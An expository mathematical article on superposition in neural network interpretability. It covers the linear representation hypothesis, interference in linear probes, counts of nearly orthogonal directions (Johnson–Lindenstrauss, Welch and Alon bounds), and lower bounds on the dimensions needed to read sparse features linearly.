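# When superposition assumptions make interpretability guarantees hold or fail

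## What do interpretability arguments assume about features?

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network carries about its input and how it computes with that information. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of d numbers, called the activation vector. In a large language model, d is several thousand. The individual numbers rarely have an obvious meaning, so researchers often study directions in the d-dimensional space instead. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network may store, such as "the text is in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction.

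The idea now called the linear representation hypothesis goes back to word embeddings, where researchers noticed that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. A substantial fraction of this literature assumes the hypothesis without testing it, to justify a tool such as a classifier fitted to activations or a vector added to them to steer the model. Whether the tool works depends on some fairly specific geometry.

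### Activations as sums of directions

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put the hypothesis as an equation. Let there be m features, and let z_i be the value of feature i on a given input, with z_i = 0 when the feature is inactive. Feature i has a representation vector a_i, the direction it adds to the activation vector when it is active. The activation vector is then

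x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m = Σ z_i a_i,

or x = Az for short, where the columns of the matrix A are the representation vectors. Only the step from z to x is linear. The features themselves can be as complicated a function of the text as one likes.

Much therefore depends on the choice of features. Lee and colleagues recall an experiment on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to the network's activations scored between 62 and 75% when distinguishing black discs from white ones, but 99% when distinguishing "my disc" from "your disc" on the same board and network. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset.

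If m is no larger than d and the directions are linearly independent, anyone who knows A can solve the equation for z. Interpretability arguments usually concern the case where m is larger than d. In a layer with d = 4,096 and a million features, for example, recovering z from x means solving 4,096 equations in a million unknowns, and infinitely many values of z fit any given x. Two further assumptions are meant to make z recoverable. The first is sparsity, meaning that at most k features are active on any one input, with k far below d. The second is that the directions are nearly orthogonal, so that moving along one hardly changes the position along another.

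### Reading one feature, and what gets in the way

The simplest way to read feature i is to pick a probe vector b_i and take its inner product with the activation vector (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results). This is a linear readout. Substituting the sum for x and separating out the i-th term gives

⟨b_i, x⟩ = z_i ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} z_j ⟨b_i, a_j⟩.

The first term on the right side is the signal, and b_i can be scaled so that ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ = 1. The remaining sum is the interference, the part of the reading that comes from other active features. Suppose five other features are active with value 1, and each overlaps the probe by 0.1. If the overlaps all have the same sign, the reading is off by 0.5. For a feature that takes only the values 0 and 1, this is the point at which present and absent become impossible to tell apart. If the signs are mixed, most of the error cancels.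 Sparsity limits the number of terms in the sum, and near-orthogonality limits the size of each.

The formula contains overlaps between probes and representation vectors, but not between one representation vector and another. Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose representation vectors are not orthogonal. Suppose a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" along its own representation vector also picks up 0.6 times the value of "happy". The probe b_cat = (1, −0.75) has inner product 1 with a_cat and 0 with a_happy, so it reads "cat" perfectly, and b_happy = (0, 1.25) does the same for "happy". The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction along which the network writes it.

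Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, reach a related conclusion by considering changes of coordinates. If we replace every activation x with Mx, for some invertible matrix M, and adjust the rest of the network to match, representation vectors become Ma_j and probes become M^{-T} b_i. Each inner product ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ is unchanged, but the angle between two representation vectors generally changes. Near-orthogonality of the a_i therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates, while interference with a suitably transformed probe does not.

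When m exceeds d, some interference remains for any choice of probes. Reading every possible z perfectly would require BᵀA, the m × m matrix of inner products ⟨b_i, a_j⟩, to be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But A and B each have only d rows, so the rank of BᵀA is at most d. The remaining question is how much interference there is on the inputs that actually occur.

Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis in two. Linear representation is the claim that x = Az, meaning that features combine by addition. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature has a probe b_i with |⟨b_i, x⟩ − z_i| < ε on every input under consideration. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector relies on linear representation. Linear accessibility matters for reading features, whether with a probe or by a neuron in the next layer, whose first operation is linear. Earlier writing often conflated the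 two claims, but they differ even in how many dimensions they require. Up to logarithmic factors, fixed linear probes need on the order of k² dimensions to read k active features, while nonlinear methods can work with a number proportional to k.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition means storing more recoverable features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's representation vector must have a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other, and some decoder (any rule that estimates the z_i from x) must recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. A set with fewer features than the number of dimensions, d, can also meet both conditions, so the features must also be counted to show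 that they outnumber the dimensions.

People often infer superposition from polysemantic neurons, but a model can have such neurons without superposition. A polysemantic neuron is a single coordinate of the activation vector that responds to several unrelated things. These neurons are common. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. To see how polysemanticity can occur without superposition, suppose a two-dimensional model stores feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The first neuron then carries (z_1 − z_2)/√2 and the second (z_1 + z_2)/√2, so both neurons respond to both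 features. The directions are still orthogonal, however, so a linear readout along either one recovers its feature without interference.

The same post lists other ways neurons can become polysemantic. A network may give one neuron to a blend of two correlated features. A small network that learns to multiply two numbers u and v may end up with neurons that respond to u + v and u − v, which look polysemantic to anyone who varies u and v one at a time. Training can also produce polysemantic neurons even though a solution without them exists. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this last case in which random initialisation happens to place several features on one neuron and regularisation keeps them there, although the layer has room for all of them. Evidence for superposition therefore has to come from the directions and from successful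 recovery, not from neuron responses alone.

### The 2022 toy model

The current discussion starts from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted a network small enough for them to know the true features in advance. Their inputs were synthetic vectors z in which each entry was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network compressed z to x = Wz in fewer dimensions and then tried to rebuild it as

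ẑ = ReLU(WᵀWz + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and b here is a vector of adjustable offsets, one for each feature. In terms of the readout formula, the columns of W are both the representation vectors and the probes. Training minimised the squared error between z and ẑ, with each feature weighted by its importance.

Without the ReLU, the network represented only the most important features, as many as it had dimensions. With the ReLU, the outcome depended on how sparse the inputs were. A model with 20 features and five dimensions still represented only five features when the inputs were dense. As the inputs became sparser, it represented more of the others, first in antipodal pairs, where one feature's vector is the negative of the other's, and later in more elaborate arrangements.

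When feature j alone is active, the output for another feature i is ReLU(z_j ⟨a_i, a_j⟩ + b_i). If the directions a_i and a_j have a negative inner product, the ReLU sets the interference to zero and the overlap causes no error. If the inner product is small and positive, a slightly negative offset b_i can cancel the interference, but it also lowers the output when feature i is active. This works well as long as features are seldom active at the same time.

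Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from these results. The toy model's features are independent, which is one obvious way it differs from real text. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on records of which words occur together in chunks of Wikipedia text, and found that interference was sometimes useful. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so picking up some "December" often improves a reading of "Christmas".

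An experimenter can read W directly from a toy model, but nobody has the matrix A for a language model, so researchers estimate it, most often with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the model.

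### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out in full the smallest case of superposition, in which a network stores two features in one dimension. The features z_1 and z_2 are independent, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores them with a_1 = +1 and a_2 = −1, so x = z_1 − z_2. A ReLU decoder estimates feature 1 as ReLU(x) and feature 2 as ReLU(−x). The best linear decoder for feature 1, allowing a constant term, is p + x/2.

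| z_1, z_2 | Probability | x | ReLU reading of z_1, z_2 | Best linear reading of z_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | p |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | p + ½ |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | p − ½ |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | p |

The usual score for such readings is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature. Perfect reading scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The ReLU decoder errs only in the last row, where both features are active and it reports neither. Its mean squared error for each feature is therefore p². The variance of a feature is p(1 − p), so

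R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is 0.89, at p = 0.01 it is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

For the linear decoder, the best attainable R² equals the squared correlation between z_1 and x. Write v for the variance of one feature. The covariance of z_1 with x is v and the variance of x is 2v, so the squared correlation is v²/(v · 2v) = 1/2 for every p. The table shows why making the features rarer does not help. When p is small, the linear decoder outputs about ½ when feature 1 is active and about −½ when feature 2 is active. Its errors become rarer at the same rate as the feature, so R² does not improve. The ReLU decoder makes errors only when both features are active, so its errors shrink in proportion to p².

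The same arithmetic explains why a network would learn this arrangement. If the whole dimension goes to feature 1 and the output for feature 2 is always 0, the total squared error is p. The antipodal pair has an error of 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/2. (If the first scheme outputs the average p for feature 2 instead of 0, the threshold is 1/3.) *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends the comparison to a layer that already has one feature on each of d orthogonal axes. Placing one more feature opposite an existing one removes error in proportion to the new feature's firing probability and adds error in proportion to the square of that probability. In that model, representing only d features is never optimal when features are rare and independent.

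### What a guarantee has to specify

A claim that "the features can be recovered" is incomplete without a statement of which inputs are allowed. In this example, x is 0 both when the two features are active and when neither is, so no decoder can tell these cases apart. The antipodal pair therefore supports a typical-case guarantee, which holds with high probability under a stated distribution of inputs. It supports a uniform guarantee, which must hold for every allowed combination, only if the combination (1, 1) is ruled out.

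*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that places red, green and blue at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) then land on the same point. If at most two of the three colours can be present, in non-negative amounts, each point in the plane corresponds to only one set of values.

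An interpretability argument also has to specify the decoder, since the same x gave an R² of 0.99 with one decoder and 0.5 with another. The decoder can be a linear readout, with or without a ReLU, or a procedure that searches for a sparse z consistent with x, as in compressed sensing.

Interpretability arguments also differ in how they measure error. R² averages over inputs, while linear accessibility bounds the error on every allowed input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues require only that the decoder identify the correct set of active features, for features that are either 0 or 1. The choice of measure can change whether features count as recoverable. For the antipodal pair, the best linear R² is only 1/2, yet the rule "feature 1 is present if x is above ½" is correct with probability 1 − p². At p = 0.01 that is 99.99% accuracy, although always answering "absent" is already 99% accurate for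 a feature this rare.

Finally, it matters whether the directions are known. Garg and colleagues' bounds are for the best possible design, in which one person chooses both A and B. Someone studying a trained network starts with neither and has to estimate the directions from activations, which some data make impossible. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) points out that two features that always occur together cannot be disentangled. When their values are equal, the activations contain only the sum a_1 + a_2, so a dictionary with that single direction fits them as well as the true pair.

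## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space?

A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but far more fit if they may overlap slightly. The overlap of two unit-length directions is their inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. The coherence μ of a set of directions is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them, so an orthogonal set has μ = 0. The numerical example is again a layer with d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, but its representation vectors are now random unit vectors.

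### Random directions

Suppose we draw two unit vectors u and v at random in d dimensions. Their overlap (dot product) depends only on the angle between them, so we can rotate the space until u lies along the first axis, which makes the overlap equal to the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and all coordinates are equivalent, so each square averages 1/d. The typical (root-mean-square) overlap is therefore 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and two vectors with an overlap that small are within one degree of a right angle.

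A million directions form about 500 billion pairs, and some pairs will overlap much more than is typical. Garg and colleagues bound the worst pair with a standard argument. They set each coordinate of each vector to +1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin toss, which gives every vector length exactly 1. The overlap of two such vectors is then an average of d independent terms, each +1 or −1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, gives

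P(|⟨a_i, a_j⟩| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2).

The chance that at least one pair exceeds μ is no larger than the sum of the chances for the m(m − 1)/2 separate pairs (the union bound), and that sum is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for d gives

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

For large m the first term dominates, so about (4 ln m)/μ² dimensions suffice. With exactly that many, the sum over pairs is at most m(m − 1)/m², which is below 1, so such a set exists. The same inequality holds for vectors drawn uniformly from all unit vectors.

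Solved for m, the formula allows up to exp(dμ²/4) directions. This number grows exponentially with d, but the growth is slow when μ is small because the exponent also contains μ². In 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions at μ = 0.2 and about 28,000 at μ = 0.1. At μ = 0.05 it gives only 12, far fewer than the 4,096 supplied by the coordinate axes. The random argument is useful only when the tolerated overlap is several times 1/√d.

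For a million directions, μ = √(4 ln m/d) comes to 0.116, which is a close upper estimate. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, derived the distribution of the largest overlap among random directions as d and m grow. When ln m is small compared with d, the largest overlap divided by √(ln m/d) tends to 2, so its leading term is also √(4 ln m/d). Under their more detailed limit law, the median for the running case is 0.110, and 90% of draws fall between 0.107 and 0.116. Using 0.12 is therefore slightly cautious. The worst pair overlaps about seven times as much as a typical one.

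### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Discussions of superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this count, though the lemma itself is about distances. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, state it as follows. Take any n points in a Euclidean space, however many dimensions it has, and any ε between 0 and 1/2. Then some map f into a space of order (log n)/ε² dimensions satisfies

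(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

for every pair of points x and y.

To get nearly orthogonal directions from the lemma, apply it to the origin and the m coordinate axes of an m-dimensional space, and shift the result so that the origin stays put. Each axis vector lies at squared distance 1 from the origin, so its image has squared length within ε of 1. Two axis vectors lie at squared distance 2 from each other, so their images lie at squared distance within 2ε of 2. Since

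2⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ = ‖f(x)‖² + ‖f(y)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²,

the two images have an inner product of at most 2ε in absolute value. Rescaling them to unit length changes this only slightly. The result is m directions with coherence of about 2ε in a space of order (log m)/ε² dimensions, the same growth as before. The usual proof of the lemma is similar too: project at random, bound the chance of distorting one difference between points, and take a union bound over all pairs.

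The lemma covers arbitrary sets of points, some of which are harder to compress than a set of axes. Larsen and Nelson proved that, for nearly the whole range of ε, certain point sets need on the order of (log n)/ε² dimensions even if f is allowed to be nonlinear. Jain (2026) covered the remaining cases in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proving that the number of dimensions needed for n points in D dimensions is, in the worst case and up to a constant factor, the smallest of D, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n)/ε², and that a linear map achieves it.

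These lower limits do not apply to nearly orthogonal directions. Larsen and Nelson point out that when ε is very small, directions built from Reed–Solomon codes (error-correcting codes made from polynomials) fit into fewer dimensions than the lemma gives.

One such construction suits the running case. Take all polynomials of degree at most 3 over a finite field with 64 elements, a number system in which addition, multiplication and division work as usual. Give each polynomial p a vector with 64 × 64 = 4,096 coordinates, one for each pair (x, y), with the value 1/8 where y = p(x) and 0 elsewhere. Each vector has 64 nonzero coordinates, so its length is 1. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so their vectors overlap by at most 3/64, or about 0.047. There are 64⁴ such polynomials, about 16.8 million. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would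 need about 30,000 dimensions to guarantee that many directions at that coherence.

There is no particular reason to expect training to produce such an arrangement. None of its overlaps is negative, so if feature values are positive, the interference from several active features adds up without cancelling.

### How small the overlaps can be

When m exceeds d, the overlaps cannot all be zero, and a short argument gives a minimum for their squares. Collect the overlaps in the Gram matrix G = AᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is ⟨a_i, a_j⟩. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. Since A has only d rows, G has rank at most d, and at most d of its eigenvalues differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when d eigenvalues all equal m/d, which makes it at least d(m/d)² = m²/d. For a symmetric matrix this sum equals the sum of all squared entries, and the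 diagonal of G contributes m to it. The rest must satisfy

Σ_{i≠j} ⟨a_i, a_j⟩² ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d.

Dividing by the m(m − 1) ordered pairs gives a minimum for the average squared overlap. The largest overlap is at least as big as the root of that average, so

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

This is the Welch bound, which *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) derives in essentially the same way.

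For the running case, the Welch bound is 0.0156, the same to three figures as the typical overlap of two random directions. Averaged over the features, the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others must sum to at least (m − d)/d, or about 243. For random directions, the expected sum is (m − 1)/d, or about 244. A careful arrangement therefore cannot noticeably reduce the total squared overlap, but it can reduce the largest overlaps, as the polynomial construction does.

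The same minimum applies when the probes are chosen separately. If each probe satisfies ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ = 1, the matrix BᵀA has trace m and rank at most d. Its trace is at most √d times the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the squared interference terms ⟨b_i, a_j⟩² sum to at least m(m − d)/d. In the "cat" and "happy" example, probes removed all interference because m and d were both 2, which makes the minimum zero.

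### Tight frames and equiangular tight frames

The total squared overlap is smallest when the d nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, or equivalently when AAᵀ = (m/d)I. Such a set of directions is a tight frame. It covers the space evenly, in that any unit vector's squared inner products with the m directions add up to m/d. For example, five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon form a tight frame in the plane. Their overlaps are unequal, about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others, but the squares summed over all ordered pairs equal the minimum, 5 × 3/2 = 7.5.

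Meeting the Welch bound requires, in addition, that all overlaps have the same absolute value. A set with both properties is an equiangular tight frame. One example is the earlier arrangement of red, green and blue at 120 degrees:

a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), a_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Every pair has overlap −1/2, and with m = 3 and d = 2 the Welch bound is also 1/2.

Equiangular tight frames exist only for special combinations of m and d. In real space, according to Fickus and Mixon, m can be at most d(d + 1)/2, which is about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. Except when m = d + 1 or m = 2d, the square root of d(m − 1)/(m − d) must also be an odd integer. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions it is 64.13, so no such set meets the Welch bound exactly. Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, give the example of five directions in three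 dimensions, where the Welch bound is 1/√6, or about 0.41, but the lowest possible coherence is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

### Alon's rank bound

For fixed d, the Welch bound approaches 1/√d as m grows and then hardly changes. In 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.0156 for both a million and a trillion directions. Once μ exceeds 1/√d, the bound alone gives no upper limit on the number of directions.

A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon supplies the missing dependence on m. As Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, presents it, suppose an m × m real matrix has ones on its diagonal and every other entry is at most μ in absolute value, with 1/√m ≤ μ < 1/2. Then its rank is at least

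c ln m/(μ² ln(1/μ)),

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on m or μ. The Gram matrix of m directions with coherence μ has rank at most d, so d must be at least this large. The matrix need not be symmetric, so the theorem also applies to BᵀA, where probes and representation vectors differ.

The proof raises every entry of the matrix to a power t. The diagonal entries don't change, and the others shrink to at most μᵗ. The rank can grow to at most the number of ways of choosing t items from d + t − 1. Once the off-diagonal entries are no larger than one over the square root of the number of rows, the eigenvalue argument for the Gram matrix shows that the rank is at least half the number of rows. The upper and lower bounds on the rank can both hold only if d is large enough.

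*New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) restates these limits as counts of directions. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) gives a maximum of 2 to the power C·d·μ²·log(1/μ), for some constant C, when μ is above 1/√d. Below 1/√d, the eigenvalue argument alone gives

m ≤ d(1 − μ²)/(1 − dμ²).

In 4,096 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows at most 6,936 directions, compared with at least 16.8 million at 0.047.

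Alon's bound and the random construction differ by a factor of ln(1/μ), apart from constants. Alon named removing this factor, for m large enough relative to μ, as the main open problem. The gap also appears in coding theory, where a binary code corresponds to a set of directions with coordinates ±1/√d. *Explicit Almost-Optimal ε-Balanced Codes via Free Expander Walks* (2026) still describes random codes as optimal only up to this factor. The gap matters little for interpretability, since ln(1/μ) is only 2.3 at μ = 0.1 and both bounds allow exponential growth in d.

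### From pairs to sums

Coherence measures the overlap between two directions at a time, but an activation vector is a sum of many. The three vectors at 120 degrees have the lowest coherence possible for three directions in a plane, yet a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0. The activation vector is therefore the same when all three features are active with equal values as when none is active, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

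The same cancellation can occur with overlaps much smaller than 1/2, which is far from orthogonal. Strohmer and Heath describe a regular simplex of d + 1 directions in d dimensions, in which every pair has overlap −1/d. Each row of the Gram matrix then adds up to zero, so the vectors do too. In 4,096 dimensions, this gives 4,097 directions that cancel completely even though each pair overlaps by only 0.00024 in size. A smaller group of 100 directions with mutual overlaps of −1/99, or about −0.01, also adds up to zero, and these overlaps are still smaller in size than the typical overlap in the running case.

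To see how this happens, consider the squared length of a sum of k unit vectors:

‖a_1 + … + a_k‖² = k + Σ_{i≠j} ⟨a_i, a_j⟩.

The squared length of a sum of k unit vectors is k plus k(k − 1) overlap terms. With k = 100 there are 9,900 overlap terms, and an average overlap of −1/99 would reduce the squared length to zero. When the directions are random, the overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel one another for a typical group of active features. A uniform guarantee must also cover the worst group that can be drawn from a million features, and low coherence alone does not rule out a group whose overlaps share a sign. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is similarly limited, since it preserves distances only between the points in the original list, which need not include their sums. A guarantee for sums must either limit k as well as coherence, or control whole groups of directions at once.

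## When can one linear readout recover every sparse combination?

Suppose that feature values lie between −1 and 1, and that an observer reads each feature with the same linear probe on every input. If the number of active features, k, is large enough, some combination of them will push a reading off by more than the tolerated error ε. With random feature directions, this happens at a small k. Better arrangements of the directions raise the limit, but none lets k grow faster than about the square root of the dimension d.

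### The coherence certificate

Take unit-length representation vectors with coherence μ, and use each one as its own probe, so that b_i = a_i. The error in reading feature i is then

⟨a_i, x⟩ − z_i = Σ_{j≠i} z_j ⟨a_i, a_j⟩.

At most k terms on the right are nonzero, and none exceeds μ in size, so the error is at most kμ for every feature and every allowed input. For an active feature, the error is at most (k − 1)μ because at most k − 1 other active features interfere with it.

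To keep the error within ε, it is enough that μ ≤ ε/k. Random directions reach coherence μ once d is about (4 ln m)/μ², so

d = 4k² ln m / ε²

dimensions suffice. This is the upper bound of Garg and colleagues, which they write as O(k² log m) for fixed ε. Squaring the number of features only doubles the required d, whereas doubling the number of active features quadruples it. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features in this sense, provided that very few are active together. With a million features and ε = 1/2, the formula asks for more than a million dimensions once k passes 67, and at that point it would be cheaper to give every feature its own axis.

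In the running case, the largest overlap among the million random directions is at most about 0.12. With ε = 1/2, the certificate covers four active features, since 4 × 0.12 = 0.48, but not five. Any coherence between 0.1 and 0.125 gives the same limit. According to the formula, covering five features would take about 5,500 dimensions, and ten would take about 22,000.

With four active features, the readout also tolerates little noise. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) applies the same certificate to binary features stored along random directions, with noise added to the activation vector. Thresholding recovers every allowed combination if the noise changes each reading by less than 1/2 − kμ, which is 0.02 here.

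The polynomial construction described earlier arranges the directions more carefully. Its overlaps are at most 3/64, so the certificate covers ten active features in the same 4,096 dimensions. The Welch bound limits further improvement, because a million directions have coherence of at least 0.0156, and kμ therefore exceeds 1/2 for any k above 32. Shi and colleagues point out that this argument limits only the certificate. It leaves open whether other probes, or a finer count of the overlaps, could guarantee more.

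### Adding up the largest overlaps

The certificate kμ treats every active feature as if it overlapped the probe as much as the worst pair does. A finer measure adds up the k largest overlaps that any single direction actually has:

M_k = max over i of the sum of the k largest values of |⟨a_i, a_j⟩|, with j ≠ i.

This is the cumulative coherence, which Joel Tropp called the Babel function. It is never larger than kμ. When b_i = a_i, it is also the exact worst-case error, because an adversary can activate the k features that overlap most with a_i and set each to +1 or −1 so that all the interference has the same sign.

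For random directions the gain is small. Given one feature, five others and a sign for each of the five, the signed sum of their overlaps with the first exceeds 1/2 with probability at most exp(−d/40), or about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ in 4,096 dimensions. A million features allow about 3 × 10³⁵ such choices, so the chance that any sum exceeds 1/2 is at most about one in a billion. The readout therefore almost certainly recovers every combination of five active features, compared with four under the simpler certificate.

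Eight active features are too many for almost every probe. Each direction overlaps with 999,999 others, and the typical overlap is only 0.016, but the eight largest add up to about 0.58 for a typical direction. When directions are random and each feature is read along its own direction, the limit is therefore between five and seven active features.

For the polynomial construction, the finer measure gives the same limit of ten. Each polynomial agrees with many others at exactly three points, so M_k = 3k/64. The limit is exact because M_11 = 33/64, which is more than 1/2.

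### A lower bound for any choice of probes

Using probes that differ from the representation vectors removed all interference in the "cat" and "happy" example, but in the running case it cannot avoid the quadratic growth in the number of dimensions needed. Scale each probe so that ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ = 1. By the trace argument given earlier, some probe has squared interference terms that sum to at least (m − d)/d, or about 243. Suppose the absolute values of that probe's k largest terms sum to at most 1/2. Then the k-th largest is at most 1/(2k), as are all the smaller ones, so the squares sum to at most 1/4 + m/(4k²). At k = 33 this is already below 243, which contradicts the lower bound. With probes scaled this way, the best possible design for a million features in 4,096 dimensions therefore handles at least 10 and at most 32 active features at this tolerance.

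For m much larger than d, the same calculation shows that d must be at least about k²/ε², but it does not say how d must grow with m. Garg and colleagues proved a bound that includes both. If matrices A and B exist such that every reading is within ε of the true value for every k-sparse z with entries in [−1, 1], then

d ≥ C (k²/log k) log(m/k),

where C is a positive constant that depends only on ε. The theorem requires ε > √5 · k^{3/2}/√m, so k cannot be too large relative to m. For a million features and ε just under 1/2, this allows k up to 36. The error must also be small enough for the task to mean something, since probes that always read 0 are never off by more than 1. Shi and colleagues state the result for a fixed ε below 1/2, k between 2 and a constant multiple of log m, and sufficiently large m.

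The proof assumes that d is too small and constructs an input on which the readout fails. Let C_ij = ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ be the entries of BᵀA, which has rank at most d. If feature i alone is active with value 1, its reading is C_ii, so every diagonal entry must lie within ε of 1. If feature i is inactive and k others are active with value 1, its reading is the sum of k off-diagonal entries in row i, and this sum must stay below ε in absolute value. The proof therefore only needs to find a row with k off-diagonal entries that share a sign and each exceed ε/k in absolute value.

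By Alon's theorem, a low-rank matrix with ones on the diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. The diagonal entries of BᵀA are only close to 1, but dividing each row by its diagonal entry makes them exactly 1 without changing the rank. However, applying the theorem to the whole matrix guarantees only one off-diagonal entry above ε/k, which is not enough to make the readout fail.

Garg and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to many smaller matrices. They take any r = m/(4k + 1) of the features and keep only their rows and columns. Each smaller matrix still has rank at most d and a diagonal close to 1. If d is below a constant times (k²/log k) log r, with the constant depending on ε, the smaller matrix must contain an off-diagonal entry above ε/k. So any group of r features includes two that interfere, meaning the probe for one picks up more than ε/k from the other. The condition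 relating ε, k and m ensures that r is large enough for Alon's theorem to apply.

The next step turns this into a count. Draw a graph with one vertex for each feature and an edge between any two features that interfere. Every set of r vertices contains an edge. Turán's theorem, a classical result in graph theory, gives the smallest number of edges such a graph can have. The most economical design divides the vertices into r − 1 groups of nearly equal size and joins every pair within a group. It follows that the graph has at least

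m²/(2r) − m/2 = 2km

edges. Each edge comes from at least one large entry of BᵀA, so the m rows contain at least 2km large entries between them, and some row contains at least 2k. With k = 5 in the running case, for example, r is about 47,600, the graph has at least ten million edges, and some probe interferes with at least ten features.

Among 2k large entries in row i, at least k have the same sign. If k features with same-sign entries are set to 1 and all others to 0, the reading for feature i exceeds ε in absolute value even though feature i is inactive. This contradicts the assumed guarantee, so d cannot be that small.

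Interference of this size can affect more than one probe. In *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix*, Malykhin (2024) studied m × m matrices whose entries all lie within 1/3 of the corresponding identity matrix entries. When the rank is at most a fixed multiple of log m, a fixed proportion of all entries are at least of order 1/√d. Malykhin also sketched how to count large entries using Turán's theorem.

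The upper and lower bounds of Garg and colleagues differ by a factor of about log k, which comes from the ln(1/μ) factor in Alon's theorem. Because the theorem does not specify its constant, the lower bound gives a growth rate but not a numerical limit for 4,096 dimensions. The near-quadratic growth of d with k is specific to linear readouts, since nonlinear recovery can work with d of order k log(m/k).

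### Thresholds, biases and activation functions

For a feature that is either present or absent, an observer may need only a yes or no answer. It is then enough that some threshold t_i separates the readings when feature i is present from those when it is absent, even if the readings are not accurate values. Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound holds under this weaker requirement. If such thresholds work for every binary z with at most k active features, and k is below √m, then d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

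The proof needs only a small change. With each probe scaled so that ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ = 1, feature i alone gives a reading of 1 and an input with no active features gives 0, so the threshold t_i must be at least 0 and below 1. If d is too small, the earlier argument finds a probe with 2k interference terms larger than 1/(k − 1) in absolute value. If k − 1 of them are positive, activating those features without feature i gives a reading above 1, which is a false alarm. If k − 1 of them are negative, activating those features with feature i gives a reading below 0, so the observer misses feature i. Garg and colleagues use the cutoff 1/k and write out only the positive case. The slightly larger cutoff 1/(k − 1) covers both cases and leaves the rate unchanged.

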